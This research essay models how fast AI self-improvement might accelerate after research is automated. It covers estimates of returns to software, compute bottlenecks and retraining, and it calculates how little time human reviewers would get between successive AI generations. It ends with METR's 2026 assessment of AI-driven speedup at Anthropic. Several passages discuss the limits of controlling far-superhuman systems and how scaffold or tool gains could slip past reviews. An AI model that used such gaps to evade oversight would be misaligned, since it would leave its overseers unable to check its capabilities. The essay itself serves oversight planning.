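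The remaining distance is the least certain input. Forethought estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes about $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and supposes that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes $10^{28}$. AI would then need four tenfold improvements to learn as efficiently as people do, and Forethought widens this to between two and six. It also estimates how much each of several changes could improve learning beyond the human brain. For example, learning from much more data might be worth 10 to 100,000 times, better data 3 to 300 times, and escaping the brain's physical constraints 3 to 100 times. All the factors together give 4 to 14 tenfold improvements, which Forethought trims to 4 to 10 in case it has counted some gains twice. The total is 6 to 16 tenfold improvements. Epoch has recorded a hundredfold gain in training efficiency for GPT-2 over three years,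 but nothing much larger over any period.

Forethought then drew values at random from these ranges and ran the model many times. It measured progress in years at the recent pace, counting gains from both chips and software. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so each year of progress represents roughly a tenfold increase.

| Progress | Probability that it takes a year or less | Probability that it takes four months or less |
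|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Forethought doesn't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a major paradigm change. It has little faith in its specific numbers, and singles out the distance to the limit as a guess. Variants that include retraining time, or AI's growing contribution before full automation, still give just under a 60% chance of three years' progress in one. The chance of ten years' progress rises to about a third in the gradual-automation variant, which also uses more favourable values for $r$ and the distance to the limit.

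Running Forethought's procedure with every input at its median gives about four tenfold steps in the first eleven months. The fifth and sixth steps take another year and a half, because $r$ falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit and progress starts to slow. All six steps take almost two and a half years. These times are inversely proportional to the initial speed-up, which is uncertain. Six steps would take about seven months with a speed-up of 32 times and almost ten years with a speed-up of 2 times.

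### Other forecasts of the speed

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated $r$ for three subfields of AI and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. In two of the three, the range of plausible values extends below 1. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, start from a software doubling time of 4.5 months, and calculate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 17 months of full automation.

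This calculation has no initial jump in speed, so all the acceleration comes from the feedback loop. The acceleration is fast because the averaged data imply a value of 1.4 for Forethought's $p$, which means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace. With Forethought's value of 0.3 and everything else unchanged, the tenfold acceleration would need about 40 doublings of software and take six years. The dispute over how fast a takeoff would accelerate is thus largely about how well research can be divided among huge numbers of workers, although most of the argument has concerned $r$. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested these models only on growth of a few per cent a year.

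The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Its current model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), follows AI through several milestones, including an Automated Coder that fully automates coding, then a superhuman AI researcher, and finally superintelligence, or far-superhuman AI. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) explains that the AI researcher's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, drives the takeoff phase.

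The emphasis on judgement makes a large difference. According to Forethought, the work behind *AI 2027* estimated that a superhuman coder would speed up software progress by a factor of 5 and a superhuman researcher by a factor of 417. Forethought's starting system is closer to the coder. Forethought roughly calculates that there is about a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than the median *AI 2027* scenario. The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecast for full coding automation three to five years later, largely because it now expects AI to speed up research less before that point. This mainly affects when a takeoff would start rather than how long it would last.

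### What a tenfold step buys

The number of tenfold increases in effective compute between human-level and far-superhuman AI depends on how much ability each one adds. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimates that developers could use one tenfold increase to run three times as many copies of a system, make each copy 1.25 times as fast and improve its ability by about 1.2 standard deviations. A standard deviation here measures how widely ability varies within a profession. In a profession of two million, someone two standard deviations above the middle ranks about 50,000th, someone four above ranks about 63rd, and someone five above would be just beyond the best person in the field.

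The evidence for this figure comes from tests with known human scores. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on a range of exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Successive OpenAI reasoning models also gained about one standard deviation each on competitive programming and mathematics. Other comparisons give larger gains. The correlation between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations per step, and the training of AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, suggests 2 to 4. Greenblatt's own estimate is somewhat above one, with huge error bars.

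Greenblatt supposes that a company that has just automated AI research can run 20,000 copies of its AI at 50 times human speed, each nearly as good as the world's best AI researchers. After six steps, it could run 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, each about six standard deviations better than the best human. He thinks a company going as fast as possible would probably get there in the first year, while Forethought's median case covers about four steps in that time.

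The threshold for far-superhuman AI is partly a matter of choice. If it is six standard deviations above the best human in research fields generally, Greenblatt's systems, which start about one below the best human, need just under six steps to reach it. If it is four, they need just over four steps. If each step is worth three standard deviations instead of 1.2, even the higher threshold takes only two or three steps. The million-fold rise used earlier is a reasonable middle value, but the true distance could be less than half as long. Forethought's 6 to 16 steps would cover the distance in nearly every case.

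The difference between four and six standard deviations may matter a good deal for oversight. Greenblatt expects that people could not, with currently familiar methods, control the systems at the end of his six steps. Systems four standard deviations above the human range might be barely controllable, with strict limits on their speed and number and extensive human auditing. If he is right, people will need trustworthy AI systems well before the takeoff ends.

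Ability may not rise evenly across fields either. Many professions could have steep diminishing returns beyond the human range, where we have no examples to learn from. AI systems can test an AI research idea within hours and learn from the result, but in biology they may have to wait for experiments on living things. Chan and colleagues think that systems could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and hacking long before they are superhuman in general. A system might then be dangerous in one field while reviewers still rated it roughly human-level on average.

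### Whether chips limit the number of discoveries

The most disputed assumption in these models is that a larger workforce can keep making discoveries without more chips. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out the sceptic's case. Machine learning researchers have to run experiments, which use computation. Better planning saves some computation, but extra researchers soon have no chips left to test their ideas on. Each new idea also needs more experiments as the easy ones run out.

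Forethought's model only partly accounts for the shortage of computation. It combines labour $L$ and computation for experiments $C$ as $L^{0.5}C^{0.5}$, so a hundred times as many researchers on the same chips provide ten times as much research input, with no upper limit. This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution, the ease with which one input can replace another, of 1. With a lower elasticity, adding researchers raises research input only up to a ceiling. If labour and chips count equally at the start, an elasticity of 0.5 caps research input at twice its starting level, and an elasticity of 0.83 caps it at 32 times. There is little data on the elasticity, and a modest change in it can make the difference between a barely noticeable speed-up and a very large one.

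The limited data that Whitfill and Cheryl Wu analysed in 2025 don't settle whether a software-driven explosion is possible. Chan and colleagues report that it looks impossible on these data if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They may have to if small experiments reveal little about what works at full scale. But researchers already use patterns from very small training runs to predict the results of much larger ones, and more research could improve those predictions.

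Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, defends the possibility of a software-driven takeoff. It argues that better algorithms have reduced the computation that experiments need and can continue to do so. This argument is incomplete because better algorithms also make the main training run more productive. If an algorithm halves the computation for every experiment but also lets the main training run do twice as much, a full-scale test still takes the same share of the chips. Better algorithms help only if smaller tests become informative enough to replace full-scale ones.

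Forethought's stronger reply is that a fixed number of near-full-scale experiments in a takeoff would be nothing new. Over the past decade, training runs grew along with companies' stocks of chips, so the number of such experiments a company could run didn't rise much, yet software improved quickly. But growing hardware also let researchers use ideas that paid off only at larger scales. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gains much more from large training runs than from small ones. Estimates of $r$ based on that period therefore count some progress that depended on more chips as software progress, and they are probably too high for a takeoff on a fixed stock.

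AI researchers consulted for *AI 2027* said they would make progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computation. If they are right, computation matters much less than a simple count of experiments suggests. But these are opinions about a situation few of them have experienced, and the slowdown may stay this small only while there are still ideas that take little computation to test.

According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion could last more than one tenfold step. On Greenblatt's scale, that would leave AI only a little better than the best human researchers. Further progress would then have to wait for new chips, and people would have years instead of months for step-by-step oversight.

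### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models in the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI will be central to building AI but doubts that it will cause an explosion. His article *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) lists three conditions for the feedback loop: AI systems must be able to keep building better successors, each successor must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and friction must not wear the process down. He expects each condition to fail to some extent. He argues that the more agents and computation a company applies to a problem, the more repetition and waste it gets.

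Lambert's most specific objection is that the research AI can now automate is too narrow. Agents can already lower a model's test loss (its error on held-back material) by trying changes and keeping what works. But a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful to people. The best researchers make many ideas work together. In the training that follows the main run, Lambert says, more than 90% of the difficulty is in the last 1 to 3% of performance. An agent that does well on one measure may be poor at balancing many.

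Lambert also appeals to the "complexity brake" described by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, in which each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The models of software progress already include such a brake, since $r$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. An $r$ above 1 means that the growing workforce overcomes it. The objection about narrow research is harder to account for, because these models start from full automation. If AI takes over only the tasks with clear scores, people remain the bottleneck for the rest. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. On this view, AI's quick gains now could come from the easiest improvements and be a poor guide to how it would do on harder ones.

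Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, but that forecast is hard to test without choosing a scale. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, points out that chess programs improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. AI progress may likewise be linear on one measure and exponential on another.

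Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop already sustains itself. They represent AI progress as a network of feedback loops and multiply the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity here is the percentage change in one quantity when the quantity before it rises by 1%. In the simple model above, the loop has two links. A 1% gain in software adds 1% to research effort, and 1% more total effort adds $r$% to software, so the product is $r$. While people still do much of the work, the first link is weaker. If 1% better software added only 0.5% to research effort, an $r$ of 1.4 would give a product of 0.7, which is too low for progress to sustain an acceleration by itself.

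Chan and colleagues roughly calculate from existing data that the loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger. This is consistent with estimates of $r$ above 1, which describe what would happen after full automation. It also means that a takeoff could begin without any new discovery if AI's share of research work rises far enough. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but acknowledge that companies' reporting is incomplete. Better data on how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labour would show how close these systems are.

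Expert opinion is divided too. In August and September 2025, interviewers asked 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities about AI that automates AI research. Twenty named it as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They agreed that recursive improvement is possible but not on when it might happen, and the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers see their firms' tools before outsiders do, but the value of those firms depends on the technology's success. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use.

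Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts the mathematical form of the standard model more than its inputs. If the growth equation uses a power of $S$, any acceleration in the growth rate makes $S$ infinite at a finite date. Other equations allow growth to keep accelerating without this happening. If the rate of improvement is proportional to $S \log S$, $S$ rises as the exponential of an exponential but stays finite at every date. A few years of accelerating progress would be consistent with either case. Unlimited efficiency also doesn't guarantee unlimited ability, since a system could learn very efficiently and still do badly at work that has no clear measure of success.

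He thinks a takeoff is likely to go through phases. Progress would speed up as AI replaces slower human work, then settle into a rapid but steady exponential, and finally level off at a ceiling. That ceiling might be far below the theoretical limits of intelligence because of the chips, the type of algorithm, missing training data or weaknesses in the system that began the process. In Ord's account, the acceleration ends earlier, when developers can no longer shorten the time it takes to produce one system and use it to build the next.

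## How many generations fit into a takeoff, and how fast do the gaps close?

In Ord's account, the acceleration ends when developers can no longer shorten the time from one system to the next. A worked example shows how quickly a takeoff could approach that point and how much time reviewers would have along the way. In this example, a software-driven takeoff covers six tenfold steps, the middle value from the estimates above, and each step ends with a new generation and a checkpoint. Software initially improves by one doubling a month. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) assumes nearly the same starting pace, which it puts at about ten times the rate when it was published.

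### Six checkpoints in seven months, 20 months or 15 years

In the simple model, the growth rate of software efficiency $S$ is proportional to $S^{1-1/r}$. The pace of progress therefore doubles once $S^{1-1/r}$ has doubled. The number of software doublings that this takes is

$$N = \frac{1}{1-1/r} = \frac{r}{r-1}.$$

If $r$ is 1.25, $N$ is 5, so software improves twice as fast after every five doublings. With $S$ starting at 1, its growth rate is $\ln 2 \cdot S^{1/N}$ per month. Adding up the time that software spends at each level gives the number of months needed to complete $k$ tenfold steps:

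$$t_k = \int_1^{10^k} \frac{dS}{\ln 2 \; S^{1+1/N}} = \frac{N}{\ln 2}\left(1-10^{-k/N}\right).$$

If $r$ is exactly 1, the pace never changes and each step takes 3.3 months, because a tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings. If $r$ is below 1, $N$ is negative and its size is the number of doublings after which the pace halves. An $r$ of 0.8 gives an $N$ of −4, and the formula works as before. The gaps, in months, are:

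| Step | $r = 1.25$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 45 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 80 |
| All six | 6.8 | 20 | 177 (nearly 15 years) |

A rule requiring one review per generation would produce six reviews in every column. The slowest of these takeoffs lasts 26 times as long as the fastest, even though the three values of $r$ are close together and well inside Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6.

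When $r$ is 1.25, each gap is 37% shorter than the one before. The first two steps take almost two-thirds of the time, and the last three, which together give a thousandfold gain, take about six weeks. The average gap is five weeks, but reviewers of late generations would get less.

In the accelerating takeoff, reviewers have slightly less time for each new generation than the table suggests, because they must review it in the gap before its successor arrives. The longest gap therefore goes to the human-level system at the start. Reviewers have 1.7 months for the first new generation, eight days for the fifth and, if the acceleration continues at the same rate, five days for the sixth. People understand the late generations least, and a fault in one of them could do the most harm. When $r$ is 0.8, the gaps lengthen instead, and reviewers have eight months for the first new generation and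 nearly seven years for the fifth.

A longer distance to far-superhuman AI adds checkpoints to the accelerating takeoff but little time. Four steps take 6.1 months and eight take 7.0, because the later steps are so short: the seventh takes five days and the eighth takes three. When $r$ is 1, going from four steps to eight adds more than a year. Uncertainty about the distance therefore affects the length of an accelerating takeoff much less than it affects the number of reviews people would have to fit into it.

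Every gap is proportional to software's initial doubling time. If that were three months instead of one, the accelerating takeoff would last 20 months and its final gap would be a little over three weeks.

### Three corrections to the curve

The formula assumes that $p$, which accounts for duplicated work and limited chips, is 1. In general $N$ is $r/(p(r-1))$, and Forethought's median for $p$ is 0.3. With $p$ at 0.3 and $r$ at 1.25, the gaps shrink from 3.1 months to 1.6, and the six steps take 13.5 months. With $r$ at 0.8, the gaps grow from 3.6 months to 8.6, and the takeoff lasts about three years instead of 15. Duplicated work and limited chips weaken both the acceleration and the slowdown, so the real spread is probably narrower than the table's.

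Forethought also gives 5 as a very rough median for $N$, but bases it on an $r$ of 2.5, which is close to its median for cases where progress speeds up. Its median $r$ over all cases is 1.2, which would make $N$ 20. So an $N$ of 5 is a reasonable guess for a takeoff that accelerates, but too low for takeoffs in general.

The second correction is Forethought's rule that $r$ falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. If $r$ starts at 1.25 and the limit is ten tenfold steps away, with $p$ back at 1, the six gaps are 2.7, 2.1, 2.1, 3.0, 6.8 and 31 months. The shortest gaps now come at the second and third steps, and the six together last almost four years. That would be far better for reviewers, because their tightest deadlines would come while the systems were still fairly close to human level.

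Nobody could safely count on this, because the two takeoffs look much the same at first. After two steps, the one with a falling $r$ is only about two weeks behind the one with a constant $r$. Forethought grants that its rule could be badly wrong in either direction, and that returns might stay near their starting value until software is within one step of the limit. Ord points out more generally that returns over any finite period can't show whether a process will explode. A company that had just completed two steps in under five months would not know whether its next four would take two and a half months or three and a half years.

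The formula also leaves out training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that two data shortages would slow a takeoff. First, developers can now improve their data by paying human experts to demonstrate their skills, but no expert can demonstrate superhuman skills, so AI systems would have to construct better examples, which would take computation. Second, new methods lack the millions of tutorials and code samples that taught AI systems about current ones, so systems that match human researchers on familiar techniques might fall behind them on techniques that AI has just invented.

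Forethought argues that such handicaps make each step harder by roughly the same proportion, so progress still speeds up. In its example, every step takes 50% longer, which would stretch the accelerating takeoff from 6.8 months to 10.1 and the last gap from eight days to 12 but leave the number of generations unchanged. Reviewers would get most of the added time early, when they need it least. The slowdown from unfamiliar methods might not last the whole takeoff, since Forethought expects it to disappear once AI systems learn from as few examples as people do.

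The argument depends on the handicap staying constant. If it grew with each generation, it would act like a lower $r$. Forethought names one such obstacle, algorithms that pay off only in larger training runs, though it counts this as a shortage of computation. If software progress would be half as fast without growth in those runs, the estimate of $r$ also halves. An $r$ of 1.25 would become 0.625, and the gaps would lengthen even faster than in the table's last column.

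### Thinner and thicker slices

The tenfold step is a convention, and developers could bring out new systems more or less often. For the accelerating takeoff, with a constant $r$ of 1.25, the size of a generation has these effects:

| Gain per generation | Checkpoints | First gap | Last gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold | 3 | 4.3 months | 3 weeks |
| Tenfold | 6 | 2.7 months | 8 days |
| About threefold | 12 | 6 weeks | 4 days |
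| Twofold | 20 | 4 weeks | 2 days |
| 30% | 53 | 11 days | 18 hours |

In the earlier example of a two-year takeoff at a constant pace, reviewers had about two weeks for each 30% gain. If progress accelerates, that time shrinks from 11 days at the beginning to 18 hours at the end. In 18 hours, a human team could run some automated tests but could hardly investigate a surprising result.

Hundredfold slices would allow three weeks for the last review, but they would bring back the large leaps that Bowkis and colleagues' plan is meant to avoid.

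Developers could also space the checkpoints evenly in time instead of in capability. Six checkpoints about five weeks apart would fill the same 6.8 months. The first generation would then be a little over twice as good as the starting system, and the sixth would be about 500 times as good as the fifth. The last review would be as long as the others, but it would have to cover almost half of the whole distance in capability.

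### When each generation needs a training run

So far we have assumed that a better algorithm helps the research as soon as someone finds it. But many improvements take effect only when developers train a new model with them, and Forethought estimated in March 2025 that training a leading system took about three months. That is longer than any gap between generations in the accelerating takeoff. Six consecutive 100-day runs would take 20 months, three times as long as that entire takeoff.

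Training runs have to get shorter for progress to keep accelerating. If a new method makes training twice as efficient, developers can use the same amount of computation to train a more capable model, or they can train a model as capable as the previous one with half the computation, in half the time. The second option saves that time only if they can spread the run efficiently over all their chips. If they can't, retraining would slow the takeoff much more.

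$N$ rises from 5 to 6 in Forethought's analysis because each cycle has two stages, improving the software and retraining the AI, and the whole cycle goes twice as fast only if both stages do. Five doublings of software make the research stage twice as fast, as before. Developers use a sixth doubling to halve the length of the training run instead of making the AI more capable.

Retraining therefore slows a rapid acceleration much more than a gradual one. If one doubling of software would have doubled the pace of progress without retraining, it takes two with retraining. Forethought assumes that research and training happen one after the other, but in practice researchers keep looking for better methods during a training run.

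In the worked example, every gap becomes a fifth longer and the takeoff lasts 8.1 months instead of 6.8. The last gap grows from eight days to less than ten. The pace of progress rises sixteenfold over the six steps, so a training run that took three months at the start has to take about six days by the end. Shortening the runs that much takes four doublings of software on top of the 20 that make up the distance. Reviewers can examine a partly trained model while its training continues, but six days leaves them little time to do so.

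### Why the spreadsheet is slower than the theory

Forethought also built a simple spreadsheet model in which retraining delays the takeoff by much more than 20%. In the model, a company has just trained a human-level system in 100 days, using $10^{29}$ arithmetic operations. From then on, it divides the same chips equally between research on algorithms and further training of the system. In the comparison case, without retraining, all the chips go to research and every improvement takes effect at once. The table gives the months until capability becomes infinite. No real system would reach that point, but with an $N$ of 3 and no retraining, the first six tenfold steps take up 99% of that time.

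| $N$ | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 100 days | Retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The last row also starts with a doubling time of about two weeks, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 months in the other rows. For an $N$ of 3, the formula from the worked example gives 5.2 months without retraining at the spreadsheet's starting pace, so the two calculations agree when retraining is left out. Retraining makes the takeoff about three times as long after a 100-day run and twice as long after a 30-day run.

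The spreadsheet's result differs from the theoretical estimate because the two have different conditions before the takeoff. In the theoretical estimate, AI takes over research gradually and developers shorten their training runs as software progress speeds up, so runs are already short by the time progress reaches ten times its old rate. The spreadsheet starts with progress at ten times the old rate and runs still at 100 days, as if full automation had arrived unexpectedly. The system then already has 100 days' worth of training, and for the first 60 days or so, extra training adds very little to that total, however good the new algorithms are. After a 30-day run, there is less accumulated training to surpass, so new methods show their effect sooner.

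Here, sudden automation gives people more time than gradual automation does after the human-level system appears (16 months rather than five in the middle row), because nobody has prepared the shorter training runs. This differs from the usual picture, in which sudden automation is the worrying case for oversight. Gradual automation gives people more practice with weaker systems but shorter gaps once the stronger ones arrive.

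Forethought concluded that a software explosion in under ten months was unlikely unless training runs had already shortened to a month or less, or other kinds of improvement were large. It published the analysis as a rough research note and has less confidence in it than usual. The spreadsheet assumes that the modeled company trains its system continuously, so it has no separate generations and gives a duration for the takeoff but no number of checkpoints.

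### If the gaps stop closing

To count checkpoints, we need a model in which each new system joins the research only when it is finished. Ord uses models of this kind and calls the gap between one system and the next the *generation time*. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, capability can still grow faster than exponentially through larger improvements in each generation, but it can't reach infinity by a fixed date.

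The worked example can be recalculated on that basis. Suppose $r$ is 1.25 and software starts at the same pace, but each generation does all the research until its successor is ready, after a fixed time:

| Gap | Generations needed for six steps | Duration | First leap | Last leap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 | 12 months | 1.7-fold | 10-fold |
| 3 months | 7 | 21 months | 3.4-fold | 38-fold |

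With a three-month gap between systems, the takeoff lasts about three times as long as the original 6.8 months, much like the spreadsheet with a 100-day run. Reviewers have three months for every system, far more than eight days. But the capability gaps between systems widen, and the last system is 38 times as good as its predecessor.

Burtsev (2026) derives the speed limit on these leaps in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He defines $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ as the ratio of how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity to how quickly further progress gets harder. He named it by analogy with the number of new infections that one patient causes. Small improvements grow from cycle to cycle if $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In the simple model used here, $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ equals $r$.

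When research is slow, adding researchers speeds up the amplification. When research is very fast, the length of the development cycle limits the amplification, and the effect of an improvement can grow by a factor of at most $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ per cycle. If $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is 1.25 and a cycle takes three months, the pace of progress would need more than nine months to double, however many AI researchers the company could run. Without any delay, it would double in under four months. By the same rule, each leap in the table contains at most 25% more doublings than the one before.

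Burtsev's cycle runs from an improvement to its return in a *validated* successor, so it includes the time for evaluating and deploying a system as well as training it. A compulsory review that lengthens the cycle therefore lowers the speed limit as well as adding a pause. His numerical scenarios illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. He also makes the doubtful assumption that work cannot get around the delay.

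### Improvement with no training run

Developers can make an existing model much better without training a new one. They can give it a web browser, write better prompts, add software that divides up its work (a scaffold), or have it produce several answers and pick the best. They can also train it a little further, which is called fine-tuning. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured such gains by how much more training computation would have had the same effect. Most of the enhancements they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

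On a log scale, a fivefold increase is 0.7 of a tenfold step, and a twentyfold increase is 1.3 steps. A single enhancement could therefore take a system most of the way to the next generation, or past it, without changing the underlying model. The figures come from a survey of published results on 2023 systems, with no new experiments. Different enhancements help with different tasks, so a fivefold gain on one benchmark does not make a system five times better trained in general, and gains from several enhancements may not add together.

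Reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) is a later example. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, argues that it put AI about two years ahead of its earlier trend in 2024 and 2025. Companies achieved this without increasing their computation faster than before, because the new method used only a fraction of it. Reinforcement learning is still training, but a reviewer watching for the next very large training run could have missed how much it added.

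Gains in running efficiency are even harder to assign to a generation. For example, developers can store a model's numbers less precisely, train a small model to imitate a large one, or send easy tasks to systems that use less compute. As in the hardware explosion described earlier, extra copies of the same system don't count as a new generation, but they enlarge the research workforce and bring the next generation sooner. Forethought estimates that $r$ is between about 1 and 2 for running efficiency alone. On that estimate, a takeoff could keep accelerating even if the AI systems became more numerous but no smarter.

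The retraining argument doesn't cover improvements that need no retraining. Forethought says its model without retraining fits gains from better prompts, tools and running efficiency, and perhaps fine-tuning. If these gains were enough to sustain a takeoff, it would take five months rather than 16 in the middle row of the spreadsheet table, and people would never have a newly trained model to inspect.

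Suppose, in the worked example, that training runs take three months and developers can't shorten them, but other kinds of improvement keep progress on the accelerating curve. The first run finishes after three months, when the AI has advanced 1.2 steps, and the second after six months, when it has advanced 3.9. The AI covers the remaining two steps in the next three weeks, without another run. Reviewers who examined only newly trained models would hold two reviews instead of six and would never see the most capable systems.

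Ord doubts that the quickest loops could go so far. The loops that feed AI progress take seconds for redesigning a scaffold, months for better main training runs, and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology. The quickest ones change only a tiny part of what makes a system good at AI research. An agent that kept redesigning its own scaffold would probably make some gains and then stall, because its underlying model would not change. Forethought also acknowledges that enhancements may bring sharply diminishing returns while the underlying model is fixed.

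If they are right, each training run would most likely be followed by a burst of improvements that need little compute, which fades until the next run. Even so, reviewers might approve a model on the day its training ended and find a few weeks later that, with new tools, it was a step beyond what they had examined. Reviewing small changes together, as suggested earlier, would then need a trigger, such as a set amount of measured gains since the last review, whatever their cause. The company would have to test its systems continually on AI research itself, the work that matters most here. A single twentyfold enhancement could also exceed the threshold, so reviewers would need to see large changes before the improved system went back to work.

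Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for main training runs and reinforcement learning. Successive reports would show whether the gaps were closing, and by what proportion each time. In the worked example where $r$ is 1.25, regulators could calculate that proportion from the first two gaps, of 2.7 and 1.7 months, with more than two months of the takeoff remaining. Reports limited to training would not cover scaffolds and tools, where the wait for the next version can be too short for any human review.

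## How far apart are frontier generations in late 2026?

Ord's suggestion that companies report their generation times now has a partial precedent. On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's systems are improving, and press accounts of its report give rough finishing dates for three models that Anthropic has kept internal. We can use the rate of improvement and these dates to estimate the gap between generations at one leading company.

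### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length, they also saw internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training computation, records of algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents and staff surveys.

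Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April, uses an internal version of the index. In the main published result, METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), equivalent to about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

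METR bases its overall judgement partly on evidence that it could not publish. It thinks Anthropic now improves its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speedup. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

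If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI would be multiplying its pace by about 1.7. This helps reconcile METR's finding with Anthropic's statement in August, reported by Benzinga (2026), that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR compares the current pace with the past, while Anthropic compared it with the pace it would have without AI, so both statements could be true.

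The comparison doesn't fully resolve the disagreement. METR also reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had lowered its confidence because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered improvements. It later raised its estimate to at least 1.5 times the old pace when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and to 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher still because it includes newer, unreleased models.

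Outsiders can check little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact it, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company also refused a few of METR's requests for data. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models, and its team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

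METR also notes that its index covers tasks with easily verified results, which may exaggerate the real improvement. Lambert's objection about narrow research applies here, since such research may raise benchmark results more than general usefulness. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

### The gap between internal models

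METR calls the three unreleased models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, their training runs finished in July, August–September and September–October respectively. The midpoints of those ranges are about six weeks and then four weeks apart, but the average gap could be anywhere from two weeks to two months.

The pace of progress gives a rough idea of how large a step each model took. Effective compute was growing about tenfold a year before the acceleration. If Anthropic's index tracks effective compute, the possible values of the speed-up imply the following:

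| Pace compared with the old one | Time for a tenfold step | Gain in five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no acceleration) | 12 months | 25% |
| 1.3 | 9 months | 33% |
| 1.9 | 6 months | 52% |
| 3 | 4 months | 94% |

Each internal model, finished five weeks after the last, would then have about 50% more effective compute, far less than the tenfold step in the worked examples. Small steps suit Bowkis and colleagues' plan, but five weeks is too short even for the three-month reviews assumed earlier. If reviewers waited for a tenfold step, they would have about six months, during which Anthropic would finish five or six models.

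These are averages, and an individual model could be a much larger step. The three models also may not be successive generations, because a company can train models of different sizes at the same time. Most public information about their relative strength concerns the first, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

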